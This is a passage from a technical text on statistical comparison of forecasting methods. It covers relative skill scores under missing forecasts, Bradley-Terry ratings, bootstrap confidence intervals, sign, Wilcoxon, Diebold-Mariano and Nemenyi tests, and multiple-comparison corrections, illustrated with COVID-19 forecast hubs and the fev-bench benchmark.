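Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, proposed comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts that both had made. The calculation has three steps:

1. For models $i$ and $j$, divide the mean score of $i$ by the mean score of $j$ on their shared forecasts. The result is the ratio $\theta_{ij}$.
2. Take the geometric mean of model $i$'s ratios against all $M$ models, including its ratio of 1 against itself: $\theta_i = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} \theta_{im}\right)^{1/M}$.
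3. Divide by the baseline's value, which gives the relative skill $\theta_i / \theta_{\text{base}}$.

The baseline has a relative skill of 1, and lower is better. A relative skill of 0.8 corresponds roughly to a skill score of 20%. Comparing models only on the weeks they share removes the advantage of choosing easy weeks. Suppose the baseline scores 10 in a quiet week and 100 during a wave, and an equally accurate model submits only in the quiet week. The model's average of 10 looks far better than the baseline's 55, but the ratio of their scores in the shared week is 1.

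With complete data, every comparison uses the same forecasts. If $\bar{s}_i$ is the mean score of model $i$, then

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{base}}} = \frac{\bar{s}_i \,/\, \left(\prod_m \bar{s}_m\right)^{1/M}}{\bar{s}_{\text{base}} \,/\, \left(\prod_m \bar{s}_m\right)^{1/M}} = \frac{\bar{s}_i}{\bar{s}_{\text{base}}}.$$

The competitors cancel, and the result is a ratio of mean scores. The method should therefore be grouped with the ratio of total errors, even though its second step uses a geometric mean. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) point out this simplification in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They found that an arithmetic mean in the second step changes the results very little.

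In the four-task example, MASE can take the place of WIS. With S, A and B as the field and S as the baseline, the relative skills are:

| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits all four tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A skips yearly output | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Skipping one task moves A from level with the baseline to first place. On the other three tasks, A's total error is 2.20, against 3.20 for S and 2.46 for B. The direct ratio of A to S is therefore 2.20/3.20 = 0.69, but A's relative skill is even lower, at 0.66, because the method also compares A with S through B. A's errors are 0.89 times B's on three tasks, and B's are 0.67 times S's on all four, which implies a ratio of 0.60 between A and S. B's excellent forecast of yearly output therefore improves A's score, even though A skipped that task.

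B's relative skill worsens from 0.67 to 0.70 for the same reason, although its forecasts have not changed. Missing results also make the scores depend on which forecasters are compared. Adding the naive forecast N changes nothing when the data are complete, but when A skips yearly output, adding N moves A's relative skill from 0.66 to 0.62 and B's from 0.70 to 0.69.

The method adjusts for the difficulty of the forecasts that two models share, but it cannot account for the failure that A avoided. Bracher calls the necessary assumption "non-informative missingness", meaning that a forecast's absence is unrelated to how good it would have been. This assumption usually holds when forecasts are missing because of a late start, but not when a team withdraws after poor results or a program crashes on difficult data.

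During the pandemic, a model's score could depend heavily on when its team submitted forecasts. Ray and colleagues report that in July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best relative WIS. A few weeks later, it predicted continued growth as the wave faded and had the worst. A team with the same forecasts that stopped submitting in between would have kept an excellent score.

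With complete data, the direct comparison $\theta_{ij}$ always equals the ratio of overall scores $\theta_i/\theta_j$, so a disagreement between them is a warning sign. Bracher compared the two for 12 models over 15 weeks in 2020 and found them close for most pairs. On shared forecasts, the error of the hub's ensemble (a combination of the teams' forecasts) was 0.51 times the baseline's, and the overall scores implied 0.52. But the model GT-DeepCOVID had 1% more error than the baseline on their shared forecasts and 12% less according to the overall scores. A user choosing between those two should look at the shared forecasts first.

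Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) present software for the method in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. They advise users to check which forecasts are missing before scoring, and to compare only models that have submitted at least half of the forecasts. Otherwise, two models may have no forecasts in common.

### Results for COVID-19 deaths

Cramer and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of weekly deaths in US states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They included models with complete forecasts for at least 25 locations in at least 47 of those weeks. The 28 models that qualified each made between 9,660 and 15,460 state-level forecasts. The baseline repeated the latest week's deaths, with a spread based on past weekly changes. A seasonal-naive forecast was not possible at first because a new disease has no previous season.

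| Model | Relative WIS | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 |

The ensemble's relative WIS of 0.61 means its error was 39% lower than the baseline's, after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts. Of the 28 models, counting the ensemble and the baseline, 18 scored below 1.

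Cramer and colleagues recomputed the scores with different thresholds for including models, and with and without outlying or later revised death counts. The scores and rankings were robust to these changes. This supports the choice of threshold, but it cannot show how a model would have done in the weeks it missed. They also acknowledge that their criteria may exclude valuable approaches that teams applied to only a few places or weeks.

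They also computed a rank-based measure that allows for missing forecasts. Among the models that submitted a given forecast, the best gets a standardised rank of 1 and the worst gets 0. Without ties, a model's standardised rank is the share of the others it beat, so it works like a win rate for one forecast. The ensemble was the only model in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

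Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the ratio method in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. They built ensembles from every combination of models in the European COVID-19 hub that were jointly available for at least half of the study period. These ensembles covered different dates, so the team compared them using ratios on shared dates. In most cases, the largest gains came from increasing an ensemble from two models to four. Another set of ensembles covered every date, so the team divided their scores by those of the reference ensemble, which gives the same result as the full method when nothing is missing.

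*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies the method to estimates of each variant's current share of infections. It cautions that some of its comparisons use different sets of estimates, because not every team covered every date and location.

### Bradley-Terry ratings with gaps

Bradley-Terry ratings can also handle incomplete results, because they account for each opponent's strength. Suppose a strong method beats a weak one on 75% of tasks. A new method P shares tasks only with the strong method and wins half of them, and a new method Q shares tasks only with the weak one and also wins half. Both have a win rate of 50%, but P gets the same rating as the strong method and Q the same rating as the weak one, which is 191 points lower. This comparison is fairer than plain win rates, provided that the strong method's advantage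 would also hold on the new methods' tasks.

TS-Arena uses Elo ratings and compares two models in a round only if both took part. The model with the lower average MASE wins. The ratings change after every round, so the final values depend on the order of the rounds. To measure this effect, TS-Arena recalculates them with the rounds in 500 random orders.

A missing result can also break Ford's condition for finite ratings. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition as a chain of wins leading from any method to any other. When S, A and B have complete results, such chains exist because S beat A on yearly output, A beat B on the other three tasks, and B beat S on all four. If A skips yearly output, no method has beaten A, so its best-fitting rating is infinite. Giving A the seasonal-naive score restores finite ratings because the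 tie counts as half a win for S.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes a second obstacle, which arises when groups of methods have no tasks in common. If one group has run only on energy tasks and another only on retail tasks, the data contain no information about which group is better. At least one method has to run on both sets of tasks before any rating or ratio can compare the groups.

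## How certain a ranking is

Even a complete and uncontaminated table of errors covers only some of the tasks its organisers could have chosen. Two methods with similar scores might swap ranks on a different set of tasks. Confidence intervals and statistical tests estimate how easily that could happen.

### Resampling the tasks

Shchur and colleagues use the bootstrap, which imitates a new choice of tasks by drawing at random from the existing ones. For two methods, the calculation has five steps:

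1. Take the table of errors, with one row per task.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the pairwise win rate or pairwise skill score from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 times in fev-bench).
5. Sort the results and find the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of them lie. These are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

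The bootstrap is paired because each draw takes a whole row, so both methods are scored on the same tasks in every resample. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the interval for the win rate excludes 50% or the interval for the pairwise skill score excludes zero. A gap that large would be rare if the two methods were equally good over the whole pool of possible tasks.

The four-task example has only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely resamples, so we can list them all. The comparison of methods A and B depends almost entirely on how often yearly output appears in the resample.

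| Times yearly output appears | Share of resamples | B's skill against A | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | −20% to −7% | 100% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 13% to 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 37% to 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 54% to 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 67% | 0% |

A has the better skill score only in resamples without yearly output, which make up (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of all resamples. This share shows how much B's lead depends on that one task, not the probability that A is the better method. On the four actual tasks, B's skill against A is 16.8% (95% interval −17% to 55%), and A's win rate is 75% (95% interval 25% to 100%). Both intervals include equal performance, so four tasks are too few to say which method is better on either measure.

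### How many wins are enough

For win rates, the sign test is a simpler check. If two methods are equally good and never tie, each task is like a coin toss. The test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. For $w$ wins on $R$ tasks, where $w$ is more than half of $R$, this probability is

$$p = \frac{2}{2^R}\sum_{i=w}^{R}\binom{R}{i}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because chance could have favored either method. With 100 independent tasks, 60 wins give $p = 0.057$ and 61 wins give $p = 0.035$, so a method needs at least 61 wins to differ from an even split at the 5% level.

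| Independent tasks | Wins needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | – |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53.2% |

With four tasks, even winning all four gives $p = 0.125$ in a two-sided sign test. A non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods are equal. A method that would win 60% of tasks in the long run reaches significance at the 5% level only about 46% of the time with 100 tasks, and 13% of the time with 20, the size of fev-bench-mini.

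The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes some account of the size of each win. It ranks the differences between two methods from smallest to largest, ignoring who won, and adds up the ranks of each method's wins. In the four-task example, ranked by proportional difference, A's three wins have ranks 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and B's single win, on yearly output, has rank 4. The result of 6 to 4 is much closer than A's 3 to 1 in wins. However, B's win would still have rank 4 if A's error on yearly output were a hundred times larger.

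Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) recommends this test for comparing two methods. In his example, a tuned decision tree earned 93 of the 105 rank points on 14 datasets, and the untuned version earned 12. The difference is significant because 12 is below the threshold of 21. But the test assumes that the differences between the methods are symmetric around their centre. A's results against B break that assumption because they combine many small wins with a few large losses.

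### The intervals in fev-bench

On SQL, the intervals of Shchur and colleagues separate Chronos-2 from all 20 other methods. They do not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5, and either could come second with different tasks or weights. TiRex's quantile errors are on average only 0.7% lower than those of TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-2.5 has slightly higher skill with MASE (30.2% against 30.0%) and with SQL on fev-bench-mini (44.0% against 43.4%).

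fev-bench gives intervals for pairwise comparisons but not for each method's overall score, because intervals for overall scores ignore the correlation between methods. Suppose method X has a relative error of 0.4 on half of 100 tasks and 0.9 on the other half, and method Y's errors are always 5% higher. X's skill score is 40%, with an interval of roughly 35% to 45%, and Y's is 37%, with an interval of roughly 32% to 42%. The intervals overlap heavily, yet X beats Y on every task and in every resample. The widths come from the mix of easy and hard tasks, which affects both methods equally.

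Pohle and colleagues also warn against treating overlapping confidence intervals as proof that a difference is insignificant. Two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap, but they may also differ significantly when the intervals do overlap. A reader comparing two methods needs the confidence interval for that comparison.

### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap interval accounts only for task mixes that are likely to be drawn from the same pool. Energy makes up 26 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench (each task is a dataset paired with a forecast horizon), so about 95% of resamples contain between 18 and 35 energy tasks. Nature makes up five, and resamples rarely contain more than ten. In the TIME benchmark, 32% of the datasets are from nature, so fev-bench's intervals don't show how a ranking would change on such a mix.

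In their marketplace study, Islam and Mohammed redrew the customers 2,000 times. The company's own method came 23rd of 25 in 1,992 of the redraws and within one place of that in the rest. Its rank among these customers is therefore very certain, but the same method ranks second on total sales, which redrawing the customers could not show.

Related tasks make the intervals too narrow. If the four-task example also contained five copies of hourly load, A would have the better skill score in about 70% of resamples instead of 32%, although the copies add no information. Real tasks are less alike, but 15 of fev-bench's 20 cloud computing tasks come from one collection of monitoring data, BOOMLET. Suppose 100 tasks fall into 25 groups of four, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The tasks then contain about as much information as 40 independent ones, and a method would need about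 66 wins instead of 61. Resampling whole groups of related tasks instead of single tasks would widen the intervals to account for this.

The bootstrap also treats each error in the table as exact. Random noise within tasks widens the interval indirectly, because it makes the rows differ more. But the interval cannot show whether a row would come out the same way with other test dates, or whether one shock, such as a pandemic, affected many rows at once. Eight of fev-bench's tasks have a single cutoff, and seven of those are retail. In the four-task example, if A's large error on yearly output came from one unusual year, every resample that includes the task would repeat that error.

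### Tests on a single task

To measure the noise within a task, forecasters usually apply the Diebold-Mariano test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let $d_t$ be one method's error on date $t$ minus the other's, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $N$ dates. The test statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / N}}.$$

Here $\hat V$ estimates the variance of $d_t$, including the correlation between nearby dates, since a method that does badly on one date often does badly on the next. A statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

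The statistic grows with the square root of $N$, so a large enough sample makes any real difference significant. If the errors are independent and the average difference is 2% of the standard deviation of the individual differences, the statistic is 0.2 with 126 errors and 5.1 with 66,068.

In the marketplace study, Islam and Mohammed pooled 126 errors on total sales, and no method was significantly better than the company's own. On individual customers, they pooled 66,068 errors, and 19 of the 24 other methods were significantly better and four significantly worse. Much of the change is real, because the company's method forecasts individual customers badly, but with so many errors even trivial differences can be significant.

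Pooled errors are also correlated, because a demand shock in one month affects thousands of customers at once. To check whether this mattered, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better. The result also depends on the error measure. Two of the methods that were significantly worse on pooled errors, LightGBM and a seasonal trend model, had a lower average scaled error than the company's method.

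A significant result on one task is weak evidence about the next task. For conclusions about methods in general, Demšar uses the number of datasets as the sample size, however many observations each contains, so fev-bench's daily M5 task would add one to the sample size.

### Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Many benchmarks test average ranks instead. The Friedman test asks whether the ranks of $M$ methods on $R$ tasks could come from methods that are all equally good, in which case each method's expected average rank would be $(M+1)/2$. Its statistic is

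$$S = \frac{12R}{M(M+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\overline{\text{rank}}_j - \frac{M+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

In the four-task example, the average ranks give $S = 6.1$. This is below the threshold of 7.8 for four methods at the 5% level, so the differences between the methods are not significant, although B beats the naive forecast N on every task.

If the Friedman test does find differences, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference, which the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, gives as

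$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6R}}.$$

The factor $q$ grows with the number of methods, from 2.57 for four to 3.57 for 21. Demšar introduced the critical-difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses bars to join those that do not differ significantly in the test.

With 21 methods and 100 tasks, the critical difference is 3.1 ranks, or about 16 points of average win rate. On SQL, Chronos-2 leads TiRex by 8 points and TimesFM-2.5 by 12, so the Nemenyi test would not separate it from either, although the bootstrap intervals do. Shchur and colleagues object that the test is often too conservative, and that a yes-or-no result does not show how large a difference is.

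Results that are not independent also distort this test. Islam and Mohammed found a critical difference of 0.37 when they counted up to eight cutoffs per customer as independent. With one random cutoff per customer, it rose to 0.92, but the order of the methods hardly changed.

### When the verdict depends on the competitors

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, published in 2016, criticises the Nemenyi test because its result for two algorithms depends on which others are in the comparison. In one of the paper's examples, which has 20 datasets, one algorithm wins the first ten and another wins the last ten. The sign test gives $p = 1$, the strongest possible result in favour of equality. Adding three more algorithms makes the average ranks of the original two differ by 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.4, so the Nemenyi test declares them significantly different.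 The three added algorithms all rank between the original two on the first ten datasets and never on the last ten, so the loser is four places behind the winner on the first ten and only one place behind on the last ten.

Adding algorithms to a comparison can also make a test miss a real difference. In a simulation in the same paper, one algorithm is clearly better than another on 20 datasets, and the sign test detects this 94% of the time. When three much stronger algorithms are added, the Nemenyi test detects it less than 5% of the time. The added algorithms do not change the gap between the two average ranks, but they raise the threshold by a factor of √5. On fev-bench the threshold is even higher, at 3.1. If one method beat another on all 100 tasks and no other method ever ranked between them, their average ranks would differ by exactly 1, so the test would not detect the difference.

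The problem also occurs with real data. On 54 datasets, the test compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier in groups of four, with the other two classifiers drawn from a set of five. It found a significant difference between the two versions for seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. The Wilcoxon test uses only the two versions' results, so it gives $p = 0.0002$ in all ten cases. The paper recommends correcting such tests for the number of comparisons.

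This correction can make the result for two methods depend on the rest of the field again. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this for the Holm correction in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*. The Holm correction sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Suppose two methods have $p = 0.02$ between them. If a third method is far worse than both, its two comparisons have tiny $p$-values and come first, so 0.02 only has to be below 0.05, and the difference is significant. If the third method is similar to both, 0.02 is the smallest $p$-value and has to be below 0.017, so the difference is not significant.

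Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found the same effect among published algorithms for classifying time series, using 108 datasets. When they replaced one competitor with another, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime on average rank, and the difference between them became significant. Replacing a weakened copy of a rival with a weakened copy of DrCIF did the same, so developers could exploit the effect. The researchers propose a matrix of pairwise results, in which each entry depends only on the two methods it compares.

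### Many comparisons at once

Dropping the correction has a cost of its own. A field of 21 methods has 210 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. fev-bench's intervals make no allowance for this. The simplest allowance is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 100 independent tasks, the sign test then requires more wins:

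| Comparisons | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61 |
| 20 (one method against all others) | 66 |
| 210 (all pairs) | 69 |

The correction is fairly easy to apply, so a benchmark could publish uncorrected pairwise results, which stay the same when models are added or removed, and let readers apply the stricter threshold. The finding that Chronos-2 beats every competitor is less exposed to this problem than a search through all 210 pairs, because one lucky comparison is not enough to produce it.

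Pohle and colleagues solve the same problem for skill scores with simultaneous confidence bands. An ordinary 90% interval should contain one true skill score 90% of the time, while a simultaneous band should contain all the true skill scores in a comparison 90% of the time. For the skill score $\text{skill}_j$ with standard error $\sigma_j$, the band is

$$\text{skill}_j \pm c\,\sigma_j.$$

An ordinary 90% interval has $c = 1.64$. For 24 skill scores, a Bonferroni band has $c = 2.87$. A narrower alternative, the sup-t band, gets $c$ from the bootstrap. Each resample gives the largest deviation of any skill score from its original value, measured in standard errors, and $c$ is the 90th percentile of these largest deviations. This $c$ is smaller than Bonferroni's if the skill scores tend to rise and fall together.

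Pohle and colleagues resample dates rather than tasks, drawing blocks of consecutive dates because errors on nearby dates are related. They tested the bands on simulated forecasts whose true skill scores were all zero. The table shows how often the bands contained all 24 true scores, against a target of 90%. In the columns with strong dependence, 60% of a date's deviation from the average carries over to the next date.

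| Band | 100 independent dates | 400 independent dates | 100 dates, strong dependence | 400 dates, strong dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals | 26% | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| Sup-t | 86% | 90% | 56% | 74% |
| Bonferroni | 91% | 93% | 62% | 81% |

More data does not fix the ordinary intervals, because they don't account for the number of comparisons. The simultaneous bands have close to the target coverage when dates are independent, but they are too narrow when dates are strongly dependent, because the bootstrap underestimates the variance. Pohle and colleagues therefore recommend the wider Bonferroni bands for time series.

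One of their case studies compares two versions of a statistical model that forecasts US economic growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate. One version lets the relationships between these variables change over time, and the other keeps them fixed. The test covers 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019, with forecasts made one to eight quarters ahead.

| Forecast | Skill of the changing version | 90% band |
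|---|---|---|
| Single values, all variables and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| Probability forecasts, all variables and horizons | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| Probability forecasts, federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% |

Both overall skill scores are positive, but their bands include zero. The last row still shows a clear gain, even though its bands cover all 24 combinations of variable and horizon at once. An average over many forecasts can therefore be too uncertain to establish an overall improvement even when the improvement on some of them is well established.
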